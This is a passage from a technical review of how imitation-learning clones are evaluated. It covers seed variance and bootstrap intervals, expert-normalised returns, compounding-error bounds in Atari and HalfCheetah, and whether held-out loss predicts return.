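An imitator's score varies for two reasons. The same network does better in some episodes than in others, and networks trained from different random seeds differ in ability. Playing more episodes reduces only the first kind of variation.

Suppose that the scores of single episodes have a standard deviation of 0.20 around each network's own average, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. With three seeds and ten episodes each, the true standard error is

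√(0.10²/3 + 0.20²/30) = 0.068

Treating the 30 episodes as independent gives a standard error of about 0.04. The true standard error would still be 0.058 even with a million episodes per network, because there are only three networks.

Tumma and colleagues do not state whether their standard errors reflect variation between their three seeds, between episodes or both. Judging by the HalfCheetah scores, they seem to reflect mostly variation between episodes. Full-rank CfCs scored 0.934, 0.816, 0.877 and 0.847 at sparsities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with standard errors of 0.006 or less. It is hard to see why removing 20% of the weights should lower the score more than removing 50% or 80%. Differences between training runs would explain it, but then the true standard errors must be several times larger than the reported ones. Such differences could also explain the LSTM's lead of 0.017 over the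 CfC in that environment, even though the lead is four times the reported standard error.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. They trained five reinforcement learning algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, and gave each trained agent 100 test episodes. They then drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have found. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. They found that 50 to 100 runs were necessary to make the uncertainty in the median score across games small. The algorithm DER seemed to be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher.

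Few laboratories can carry out 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. They calculate it with the bootstrap. The researcher draws N runs at random with replacement from the original N, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages the results. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For several games, the researcher resamples each game's runs separately and then combines them.

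This worked well in their tests with about ten or more runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. Three runs can be resampled with replacement in only ten ways, ignoring order, and no resample can have an average outside the range of the original scores.

When two intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself. They also advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", because a study with few runs can easily miss a real effect. To combine games, they prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme game, and needs fewer runs than the median. For three environments as different as Seaquest, Alien and HalfCheetah, separate results are probably more informative than any average.

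Training an imitator takes much less computation than training a DQN from scratch, and running test episodes takes even less. The LSTM's standard error of 0.14 in Alien would fall to 0.02 with 49 times as much data. If the uncertainty comes mainly from variation between episodes, this would require 490 episodes per network instead of ten.

### What dividing by the expert can hide

Expert normalisation makes scores from different games comparable and partly accounts for how hard a condition is. It can also make a policy appear to have improved when it plays much worse.

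Suppose perturbed observations cut the expert's score from 10,000 to 4,000 and the imitator's from 9,000 to 4,800. The imitator's score falls by 47%, but its expert-normalised return rises from 9,000/10,000 = 0.90 to 4,800/4,000 = 1.20 because the expert's score falls by 60%.

This matters for Tumma and colleagues' Seaquest results, where the ratio of the ordinary CfC's score to the expert's was 0.97 without perturbation and 1.28 with it. They do not report the experts' raw scores, so readers can't work out how many points the CfC lost. The ratio rose by a factor of 1.28/0.97 = 1.32, which means the share of its normal score that the CfC kept was about 1.3 times the share the expert kept. The CfC could have kept 92% and the expert 70%, or the CfC 13% and the expert 10%. A table of raw returns would show how much the CfC kept, as would the imitator's perturbed return divided by its own unperturbed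 return, which is 0.53 in the invented example.

The measured gap also depends on how researchers average scores over several perturbations. Suppose the expert scores 8,000 on brightened images and 1,000 on noisy ones, and the imitator scores 4,000 and 1,500. The imitator's two ratios to the expert are 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 1.0, as if the two policies were equally good. Dividing the imitator's total by the expert's gives 0.61. Tumma and colleagues do not make clear which they calculated. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar effect in a benchmark where researchers divide every score by that of the algorithm PPO, and a few games with very high ratios then dominate the mean.

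The ratio also treats a score of zero as the bottom of the scale, but a policy that presses buttons at random usually scores something. Atari researchers therefore often use two reference points:

normalised score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

The reference is typically an average human player, but it could be the expert. If the expert scores 1,000, a random policy 600 and the imitator 800, dividing the imitator's score by the expert's gives 0.80, although the imitator has covered only half the distance from random play to the expert. In HalfCheetah, where the penalty on torques can make the return negative, this ratio can be meaningless. Spencer and colleagues argue that a new imitation method should be compared with well-tuned behaviour cloning as the lower baseline and DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the imitator reaches, as the upper one, instead of with random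 play and the expert.

The expert's mean is estimated from a limited number of episodes. If the estimate is 5% too low by chance, every imitator's score is about 5% too high. This does not change the imitators' ranking, but it can make an imitator that is slightly worse than the expert appear better.

Other choices affect what the return means. Some researchers end an Atari episode when the player loses a life, and others end it when the game is over, as Machado and colleagues recommend. In Seaquest, where the player has four submarines, the two rules give very different totals. The tester can count real points or the clipped rewards that the expert trained on. An imitator that outputs probabilities can either sample its action from them or always take the most probable one. If it gives the expert's action 95% probability at every step, sampling will pick a different action on about one step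 in twenty, while taking the most probable action will always match the expert.

### Ruling out memorised games

Machado and colleagues tested how well an agent can play deterministic Atari games by memorising actions. Their algorithm, the Brute, records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one, with occasional random changes. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, about twice the 673 points of a DQN.

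They then repeated the training and testing with sticky actions at the usual probability of 25%. In Space Invaders, the Brute's average fell to 148, while the DQN's was 687. In Seaquest, the Brute's average fell from 621 to 81, while the DQN's rose from 1,397 to 1,431. Sticky actions are a mild disturbance for a policy that responds to the screen. The emulator chooses at random again at every frame, so the old action continues for a third of a frame on average and lasts for all four frames of a step only 0.4% of the time. In a comparison in *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for training such agents, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of two agents but did not change which was better.

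Random starts are a weaker safeguard. A random number of idle frames at the beginning stops an agent from replaying a single sequence, but the game is still deterministic after that. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this protocol, and that the idle frames have no effect in the game Freeway. Starting from random points in a human's game gives more variety, but someone has to choose the points, and scores from a late start are not comparable with those from a full game.

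A recurrent imitator has more opportunity to memorise than a memoryless one, because its hidden state can track the time step. If the 100 recordings are nearly identical, the network could learn which action comes at which step and depend little on the screen. Tumma and colleagues mention neither sticky actions nor random starts. Their Atari tests or training must have included some randomness, since ten identical episodes from identical networks would have given a standard error of zero. The variation could have come from the starts, randomly drawn actions or just the three training seeds.

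Memorisation would distort the perturbed scores even more than the unperturbed ones. Blur and noise change the image but not the game, so a policy that replayed a fixed sequence of actions would keep its full score while the expert's fell, and the policy's expert-normalised return could rise well above 1. There is no evidence that Tumma and colleagues' networks did this. Repeating the perturbation test with sticky actions, for both the expert and the imitators, would rule it out.

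## How action errors feed back into later observations

The usual guarantees for supervised learning assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data. An imitator in closed loop breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. Researchers call the resulting change in the distribution of observations covariate shift.

### From one wrong action to the next

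An episode begins with no shift, because the imitator starts from the same positions as the expert. Suppose it picks the expert's action 99.9% of the time. In one episode out of 1,000, its first action is wrong and leads to an observation that the expert would not have produced. In the other 999, it is still on the expert's path and has the same 0.1% chance of error at the next step. The share of episodes that have left the path keeps growing unless the imitator can return to it.

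Once the imitator leaves the expert's path, it is also more likely to make another mistake, as in the missed shark example. Suppose it errs on 0.1% of steps in familiar situations and 20% in unfamiliar ones, and every mistake in a familiar situation leads to an unfamiliar one. If it has a 10% chance of returning to a familiar situation at each step, it spends about 1% of its time in unfamiliar ones and errs on 0.3% of all steps. If the chance of returning is only 1%, it spends 9% of its time in unfamiliar situations and errs on 1.9% of all steps. A test on the expert's recordings would show a 0.1% error rate in both cases.

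### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these compounding errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's trajectories.

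One way to derive the bound is to imagine the expert and the imitator playing the same episode side by side, with the same random events:

1. Let ε_s be the probability that they disagree at step s of an expert trajectory. Since ε is the average of these probabilities, they add up to Tε.
2. Until the first disagreement, both have taken the same actions and received the same observations, so their costs are equal.
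3. The probability that the first disagreement has happened by step t is at most ε_1 + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε.
4. After that, the imitator may pay up to 1 more per step than the expert. Its expected extra cost at any one step is therefore at most Tε, and over T steps it is at most T²ε.

If the error rate is the same at every step, a more careful count gives about half of this, because later mistakes affect fewer steps.

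The error rate ε alone is not enough to prove a much tighter general bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It makes a mistake with probability ε when given the correct previous item, but when it has to use its own previous prediction, a mistake can carry forward. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 items, their formula gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with one if the program always received the correct previous item.

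The bound needs no assumptions about the task or the learning method. It also holds for recurrent imitators, because until the first disagreement the network receives the same inputs as in the recording and therefore has the same hidden state. However, ε has to be measured by running the network through whole trajectories, because resetting the hidden state at the start of each short window gives the error rate of a slightly different policy.

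The bound also assumes that the imitator plays under the same conditions as the expert did when it was recorded. It doesn't cover Tumma and colleagues' tests with blurred or noisy observations, because the imitator's inputs then differ from the recorded ones before it makes any mistake.

### Discrete actions and the chance to recover

An imitator with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 0.999^t chance of making no mistake by step t. Summing this over a 1,000-step episode gives an average of 632 steps before the first mistake. If every step from the first mistake onwards is worthless, the imitator loses about 37% of the episode.

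The quadratic bound on the loss here is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 steps, the whole episode. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/T. At 99.99% accuracy, the actual loss is 48 steps and the bound is 100. At that accuracy, doubling the episode length raises the loss to 187 steps, nearly four times as many.

Now suppose the imitator can recover and loses only 10 steps per mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it makes an average of one mistake per 1,000-step episode, so it loses 10 steps, or 1% of the episode.

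Ross and colleagues have a second bound for tasks that allow recovery:

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example u is 10. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

ε′ is the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the expert on the imitator's own rollouts, rather than on the recordings. The 1% loss in the example therefore holds only if the imitator is as accurate on its own path as on the expert's. DAgger is meant to reduce ε′ directly.

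Spencer and colleagues show that if no situation is more than C times as common in the imitator's play as in the expert's, then ε′ is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 5, the loss in the example could reach 50 steps. If the imitator reaches situations that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the T²ε bound applies. Spencer and colleagues call this the hard regime if the imitator's network also cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. If it can, the problem is easy, because enough data should bring ε down to zero.

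Recoverability matters a lot in Atari because a cloned DQN is likely to disagree with its expert often. Many of the expert's choices are between actions with nearly equal Q-values, so a disagreement rate of several percent would not be surprising. At 5%, the first disagreement comes after about 20 steps on average, or just over a second of play. If no mistake could be undone, the clone would match the expert's play for only about the first 2% of a 1,000-step episode. Tumma and colleagues do not report how often their networks disagreed with the expert. But if their full-rank CfC disagreed at a similar rate, most of its disagreements in Seaquest must have been harmless or easy to correct, because it earned 97% of the expert's return.

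A collision in Seaquest destroys only one submarine, and play resumes with the next one in a situation that probably looks much like the start of a recorded episode. Losing the last submarine is far worse because it forfeits all the points the expert would have gone on to score.

### Continuous actions and stability

In HalfCheetah, a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's torques, so it makes a small error at nearly every step. The return depends on whether these errors die out or build up. A simple model is

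x_{t+1} = a x_t + d

where x is the robot's deviation from the expert's path, d is the new error at each step, and a is the factor by which the existing deviation grows or shrinks. If x starts at zero, the deviation after t steps is d(aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1). For d = 0.001 this gives:

| a | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 346 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
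| 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The imitator makes the same error at every step in all three rows. At a = 0.95 the loop is stable, and the deviation settles near 0.02. At a = 1.05 it is unstable, and the deviation passes 300 within 200 steps. A real robot would fall long before that. If a deviation of 1 is enough to ruin the gait, the unstable imitator reaches it at step 81, four seconds into a 50-second episode.

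Reducing the error does not help much if the loop is unstable. Halving d to 0.0005 halves every number in the table, but at a = 1.05 it delays the failure by only about 14 steps.

The value of a depends on the imitator as well as the robot. Suppose the physics alone would multiply a deviation by 1.20 at each step. An imitator whose corrections remove 0.25 of the deviation has a = 0.95, and one whose corrections remove 0.15 has a = 1.05. Both can have nearly the same error on the recordings, because the expert rarely deviates from its path and the recordings therefore contain few corrections. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that the feedback between the robot and the imitator can also amplify the effects of small random changes in the weights during training.

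Tumma and colleagues' recurrent networks earned returns only 5% to 7% below the expert's over 1,000 steps in HalfCheetah. This suggests that their errors stayed small, since an unstable imitator would have lost its gait early in the episode.

### Logarithmic loss and the length of the episode

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that many researchers were too pessimistic in concluding from the quadratic bound that behaviour cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. They count the episodes in which the policy disagrees with the expert, rather than the individual steps.

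Let ρ be the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, the imitator gets the same return the expert would have. Otherwise it loses at most R_max, the highest possible return, assuming returns can't be negative. The average loss in return is therefore at most R_max × ρ. Covariate shift doesn't affect ρ, because the expert's and the imitator's episodes are identical up to the first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them is playing.

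The error rate per step doesn't measure how mistakes are distributed across episodes. If an imitator errs independently on 0.1% of steps, 63% of its 1,000-step episodes contain at least one mistake. If it plays one episode in 1,000 entirely wrong and the rest perfectly, its error rate per step is the same, but only 0.1% of its episodes contain a mistake (ρ = 0.1%).

Training with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy used for the Atari imitators, takes whole episodes into account. Its sum over an episode is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Foster and colleagues prove that if the learner chooses from a finite set Π of possible policies and has n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ

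loss in return ≤ 8 R_max ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length of the episode does not appear. The older analysis had an additional factor of T. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R_max equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on the simulated robot Walker2d and the Atari game Beam Rider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps and rewards rescaled so that the expert's average stayed the same. The imitator's shortfall did not change noticeably with episode length in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly with length in Beam Rider. In a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute the growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex for longer sequences.

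The theorem has several conditions, and Tumma and colleagues' recurrent imitators meet only some of them:

- **The policy uses the same weights at every step.** This is true of any recurrent network. Its memory is not an obstacle either, because the theorem still applies if the "state" is the whole history of observations.
- **The expert is deterministic.** A DQN that always takes its highest-valued action meets this condition. If the expert chooses randomly, the guaranteed loss shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of episodes needed can again grow with T².
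- **Π contains the expert's exact policy.** This is doubtful for a recurrent network with 64 hidden units that imitates a DQN of a different design. Foster and colleagues made sure of it by giving the imitator the expert's architecture. If even the best available policy has some error per step, the factor of T can return.
- **Training minimises the loss over whole episodes.** Training on short windows with the hidden state reset to zero only approximates this.

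The bound is also far too loose to predict a score. A CfC with 61,632 parameters of 32 bits each has a ln|Π| of about 1.4 million, so with 100 recorded episodes the upper limit on the loss is over 100,000 times the highest possible return. The result is useful for what it implies about episode length, and it makes the quadratic bound a poor default assumption for Atari imitators.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

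Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the imitator matching the expert exactly for whole episodes. This is practically impossible with continuous actions, since a torque of 0.5999 counts as a disagreement if the expert chose 0.6. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can become arbitrarily small with enough data while its actions still differ from the expert's at every step. The Walker2d result is therefore evidence about that robot, and the theorem does not guarantee that it holds for others.

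They also prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. In their main theorem, the system returns to its normal path after a disturbance, both when left alone and when the expert controls it. Yet for some such systems the imitator's error in closed loop is at least on the order of

min(1.05ᵀ × ε, a constant)

where ε is the error achievable on the expert's recordings, and the constant depends on how smooth the imitator's policy is. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000.

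The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has two state variables, x and y, and x is always zero in the relevant recordings. In system A, x would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its interaction with y limits this growth. The expert's actions cancel this interaction, which does no harm because the expert also corrects x directly. An imitator that copies the recorded actions also cancels the interaction but has no example of how to correct x.

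Suppose the imitator responds to a deviation x with the action kx. With one choice of numbers from their construction, each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + k in system A and by −0.95 + k in system B. The expert uses k = −1.2 in A and k = 0.95 in B, which removes the deviation in one step. The imitator can't identify which system it is in. If it uses the expert's k for A while in B, the deviation more than doubles at every step. The best single value, k = −0.125, still makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in both systems, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

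No learning algorithm that uses only the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, can avoid this exponential growth in error if the policy it produces is smooth, has no memory, and adds at most a fixed amount of randomness to its actions. In simulations of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning did worse than random actions. Policies that committed to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking, avoided the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the theorem to justify changing how the policy acts and how the data are collected, instead of the learning procedure.

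The main theorem does not cover recurrent imitators because they have memory. A policy with memory can identify which system it is in from how a deviation develops. Without correction, x keeps its sign from one step to the next in system A and flips sign in system B. Simchowitz and colleagues give a formula for a policy that uses this kind of information to remove the deviation within a few steps. But a recurrent network seems unlikely to learn such a strategy by cloning, since x is always zero in the recordings.

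Another of their theorems does cover policies with memory. If the system is unstable when left alone, the error can double at every step up to a fixed limit, however the imitator is designed. But for 1,000 steps the proof needs at least 61 state variables, and HalfCheetah's observation has only 17 numbers. Both theorems are also worst-case results, which show that very difficult systems exist, and Tumma and colleagues' scores suggest that HalfCheetah is not one of them.

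More varied recordings can prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert stabilises the system and its trajectories are spread smoothly around the normal path, the error of a smooth cloned policy grows only in proportion to episode length. The recordings then show how the expert corrects deviations in every direction. Adding small random disturbances during recording can produce this spread. If Tumma and colleagues' PPO expert sampled its torques at random during recording, their HalfCheetah data may have had some of this benefit.

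Policies may also fail in closed loop for reasons other than compounding errors. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies on an unlimited stream of simulated robot-arm demonstrations. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Compounding errors could explain this, because choosing more often gives a policy more chances to err. But Park and Levine cite a recent result in which a policy that chose at every step, from a delayed observation, performed as well as one that committed to several actions. They suggest that the policies may instead have failed because the demonstrator's actions depended on more than the current state. This explanation is less likely to apply to Tumma and colleagues' experts, since a standard DQN or PPO network chooses each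 action from its current input alone.

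## What the held-out loss says about return

Training a clone produces many networks because researchers save copies of the weights, or checkpoints, during training and often try several learning rates and random seeds. Comparing these networks by held-out loss takes the least compute because it needs no rollouts. Tumma and colleagues used held-out loss to choose each model's learning rate.

The results of two studies of cloned reinforcement learning agents seem to conflict on whether loss predicts return. In simulated robots, Block and colleagues found that networks with almost the same loss had very different returns. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* that return in Atari games rose steadily as the loss fell.

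### Smooth loss, erratic return

Block and colleagues tried to make cloning as easy as possible. They trained experts for HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and removed the experts' randomness. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each expert, trained imitators on 900 and held out 100. Their standard imitator, a memoryless network with four layers of 1,024 units, was larger than the expert. Too little data or too small a network therefore could not explain a poor return.

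In Walker2d, the held-out loss fell smoothly while the return fluctuated. Block and colleagues tested the network after every update for a short part of the run. Over those updates, returns varied by more than half of the maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. They also mapped the returns of thousands of networks whose weights differed slightly from a saved checkpoint's. Good and bad policies were next to each other in this map, although the loss changed gradually across it.

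They call the cause gradient variance amplification. Each training update uses a small random batch of data, so the change to the weights is partly random. This randomness barely affects any single action, but in closed loop, small differences in action can grow over 1,000 steps and make a walking robot fall over.

Block and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has one weight, θ, whose correct value is μ. The loss is ½(θ − μ)². The return is −(θ − μ)² as long as θ is within a distance ε of μ, and −C beyond that. If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, increasing the error in θ from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the loss from 0.004 to 0.006 but lowers the return from −0.008 to −100. Random updates can keep moving θ back and forth across the ε boundary while the loss stays close to zero.

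If randomness in the updates causes the swings, reducing it should remove them and adding data should not. Block and colleagues found this pattern in Walker2d. The swings persisted when every update used newly recorded episodes. Neither changing the size of the network nor using standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed them. Larger batches and a fast-shrinking learning rate reduced the swings, but both made training take more compute.

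The size of the effect depended on the robot. In the middle half of training, the standard network's return varied over a range equal to 37% of the expert's return in Hopper, 29% in HalfCheetah, 15% in Ant and 3% in Humanoid. The HalfCheetah clone also ended with only 60% of the expert's return, despite a loss of 0.011. Tumma and colleagues' recurrent clones did much better in HalfCheetah, but they copied a different expert.

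Block and colleagues tested Transformers, which received the last 32 states and actions, but not recurrent networks. At all 12 combinations of depth and width in Walker2d, the Transformer had a lower loss than the memoryless network, but in nine of them its return fluctuated more during training.

### Averaging the weights

The most effective cure was to average the weights over many updates. An exponential moving average (EMA) follows the rule

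θ̃_{t+1} = (1 − γ) θ̃_t + γ θ_{t+1}

where θ is the current set of weights, θ̃ is the running average and γ is a small number. Training continues from θ as usual, and only the test uses θ̃. If γ is 0.001, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, whose random parts largely cancel out.

In Walker2d, averaging reduced the range of returns in the middle half of training from 0.19 to 0.03 for the standard network. For a Transformer of the same depth and width, the range fell from 0.56 to 0.10. By the end of training, the learning rate had fallen to zero, and both networks matched the expert with or without averaging. Averaging therefore matters most if training stops early or the learning rate stays constant. With a constant rate and 500 recorded episodes, the Transformer's final return was 0.60 without averaging and 0.97 with it.

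Block and colleagues report that averaging never hurt performance. Their results mostly support this, although the memoryless HalfCheetah clone had a final return of 0.54 with averaging and 0.60 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging can fail if it skips too many updates. For the standard Walker2d network, adding every fifth set of weights to the average worked as well as adding every one, but adding only every hundredth gave a final return of 0.22.

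Kripner and Straka (2026) found a similar effect with a robot arm in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They trained π0.5, a large pretrained network, to move a chess king between two named squares. They tested each network in 1,000 simulated trials, for a margin of error of about three percentage points. One run at a constant learning rate succeeded in 29% of trials after nine tenths of its 165,000 updates. Finishing the run at the same rate raised this to 49%, while lowering the rate to zero over the last tenth raised it to 60%. Averaging the weights over the last tenth gave 57%.

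These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison between two architectures, so an experimenter who compares checkpoints from constant-rate runs may be measuring the random effects of the last few updates.

### Atari clones of different sizes

Tuyls and colleagues studied eight Atari games, including Breakout, Space Invaders and Q*bert. For each game, they trained an expert with PPO and recorded about a billion steps of its play. The imitators were convolutional networks without recurrent memory, with between 1,000 and five million parameters.

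With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can train a small network on many samples or a large one on few. At each compute budget, Tuyls and colleagues plotted the held-out loss against network size and got a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point gives the best size for that budget. They then had every network play 100 episodes, and the plots of return looked like the loss curves turned upside down.

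Across budgets, the return of the lowest-loss networks closely followed the formula

R = 1 / (a(1/L)^δ + b)

where L is the lowest loss at a given budget, R is the mean return of the network that achieved it, and a, b and δ are constants fitted to each game. In every game except Space Invaders, the best clones reached the expert's return.

The formula uses only the network with the lowest loss at each compute budget. It therefore shows that loss and return both improve with more computation when that computation is used well, but it does not test whether the one with the lower loss of two similar networks also gets the higher return. Tuyls and colleagues also chose games with frequent rewards, and they warn that return may improve less smoothly when rewards are rare.

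They repeated the study with Transformers as imitators in NetHack, a dungeon game that requires a long memory. From their results with smaller budgets, they calculated that with 40 billion samples, a network with 138 million parameters should reach the lowest loss, but one with 32 million should earn the highest return. Even when loss and return improve together, the network with the lowest loss may not earn the highest return.

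### What differs between the networks

Both findings can be true because Tuyls and colleagues compared networks with very different losses, while the neighbouring checkpoints in Block and colleagues' study had almost the same loss. Suppose part of the return depends on the loss, and the rest varies randomly between networks with equal losses. If the two parts are independent, the strength of the correlation is

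s_loss / √(s_loss² + s_random²)

where s_loss and s_random are the standard deviations of the two parts. Let s_random be 0.15. If the networks differ greatly in loss, so that s_loss is 0.30, the correlation is 0.89. If they have similar losses and s_loss is only 0.03, it is 0.20.

The two studies also used different environments, which could be another reason for the disagreement. But Block and colleagues' own results for Walker2d show both patterns. When they varied the number of training episodes, the final loss and return of the standard network were:

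| Training episodes | Held-out loss | Return relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

Up to 200 episodes, a lower loss goes with a higher return. Beyond that, the loss falls by another 30% but the return cannot rise further. Most of Tumma and colleagues' networks also performed close to their expert on normal observations, and small differences in loss are least informative about return at that level.

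Cowling found the same contrast on a real robot arm. For a policy type called ACT, the correlation between held-out action error and success was −0.88, but the number of demonstrations alone would have produced −0.89. Among ACT networks trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was +0.28, which could easily be chance. Most networks had only ten trials, so the test could have missed a modest relationship.

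A large difference in loss is not always a reliable guide either. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared robot-arm policies on 49 simulated tasks. Among five checkpoints of one policy, saved 20,000 updates apart, lower held-out error always went with higher success. Among five policies trained on between 20% and 100% of the data, higher error mostly went with higher success, with a rank correlation of +0.90. With only five policies, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the reversal could be chance. It is still the opposite of what Block and colleagues and Cowling found when they varied the amount of data.

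### Recurrent clones of human operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had already measured how much performance suffers when policies, including recurrent ones, are chosen by held-out loss. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, they trained policies to imitate people who controlled robot arms remotely. The study produced robomimic, a widely used set of tasks and recordings, and its recurrent form of behaviour cloning, BC-RNN, became a standard baseline.

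Memory helped most in long tasks. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the recurrent clone succeeded in 71% of trials and the memoryless one in 17%. When one arm had to place a square nut on a rod, the figures were 84% and 79%. The gain was also small, four to five percentage points, in two tasks where the recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent. That agent, like Tumma and colleagues' experts, chose its actions from the current observation, whereas people's actions can depend on what they did earlier in the episode.

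Mandlekar and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout training and reported the best one. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the last checkpoint instead reduced the success rate by 10% to 100%, depending on the task and data. Luck probably accounts for some of the smaller drops. In runs with the simpler observations, they tested about 40 checkpoints with 50 trials each. If all 40 had a true success rate of 80%, the best measured rate would be about 92%. Luck can't explain a 100% drop, where the selected network never succeeded.

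The validation loss is also a poor guide to whether a policy should have memory. Park and Levine trained policies to control a simulated arm and gave some of them the last 24 states as well as the current one. The training data was an unlimited stream of new demonstrations, so overfitting was impossible. The policies with this history had a lower loss and a lower action error but succeeded less often. A recurrent clone's lower loss is therefore weak evidence that it will outplay a memoryless one.

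### When success rises with the loss

In several 2026 studies, the held-out loss was misleading even within a single run. These studies used robot arms and mostly non-recurrent policies, so they are only indirect evidence about recurrent clones in Atari or HalfCheetah.

Park and Levine trained policies for two tasks on 30,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. The validation loss fell to a minimum and then rose, but the success rate generally did not fall, and it was much higher at the end of training than when the loss was lowest. Kripner and Straka found a more extreme case with 100 demonstrations. The loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the success rate was 0%. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%.

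One reason is that the loss in these studies did not measure the error in the robot's actions. The policies used flow matching, which, like the related diffusion method, turns random numbers into an action over several steps, and the robot carries out only the finished action. During training, the network learns to remove different amounts of noise from recorded actions, and the loss measures how well it does this at each noise level.

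Cowling measured the held-out loss and the error of the finished actions at 700 checkpoints. For the diffusion and flow-matching policies, the loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Cowling attributes this to long training, which makes the network pull every noisy input towards an action it has memorised. On new recordings, this makes many of the intermediate denoising steps worse, but the finished action often fits the situation better. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs at its first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through.

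Measuring the error in the finished action helps, but it isn't enough to choose a policy. In Park and Levine's study, success kept rising after the action error levelled off. In Kripner and Straka's study, policies trained on five different amounts of data all had action errors of 22 to 24 mm after about 79,000 updates, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

This problem affects the two kinds of clones that Tumma and colleagues trained differently. In HalfCheetah, the network outputs the torques directly, so the squared error measures how far its action is from the expert's. In Atari, the cross-entropy depends on the probability the network assigns to the expert's action, but if the policy always takes its most probable action, its choice depends only on which probability is largest.

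Suppose clone A gives the expert's action a probability of 0.6 on every frame, while clone B gives it 0.99 on 97% of frames and 0.001 on the rest. The loss is 0.51 for A and 0.22 for B. If both take their most probable action, A always matches the expert and B is wrong on 3% of frames, even though B has the lower loss. If they sample their actions, A matches the expert only 60% of the time and B matches it 96% of the time. Researchers should therefore measure the error rate with the same rule for choosing actions that the clone will use in the game.

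### A few decisive frames

The loss is also misleading because it averages over all frames, including many where the exact action hardly matters. When a robot arm moves a bottle, for instance, it has to grip the bottle precisely but can carry it along many different paths. The carrying phase lasts longer and varies more between demonstrations, so it contributes most of the error.

Huang and colleagues tested whether this explains the weak link between error and success. They used an AI model to mark the critical parts of the demonstration videos, such as grasping and inserting, then measured the error only in those parts, allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies, the rank correlation with success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. Among three architectures, the one with the lowest error on the new measure was also the most successful, while the one with the lowest ordinary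 error had a success rate 26 percentage points below the best.

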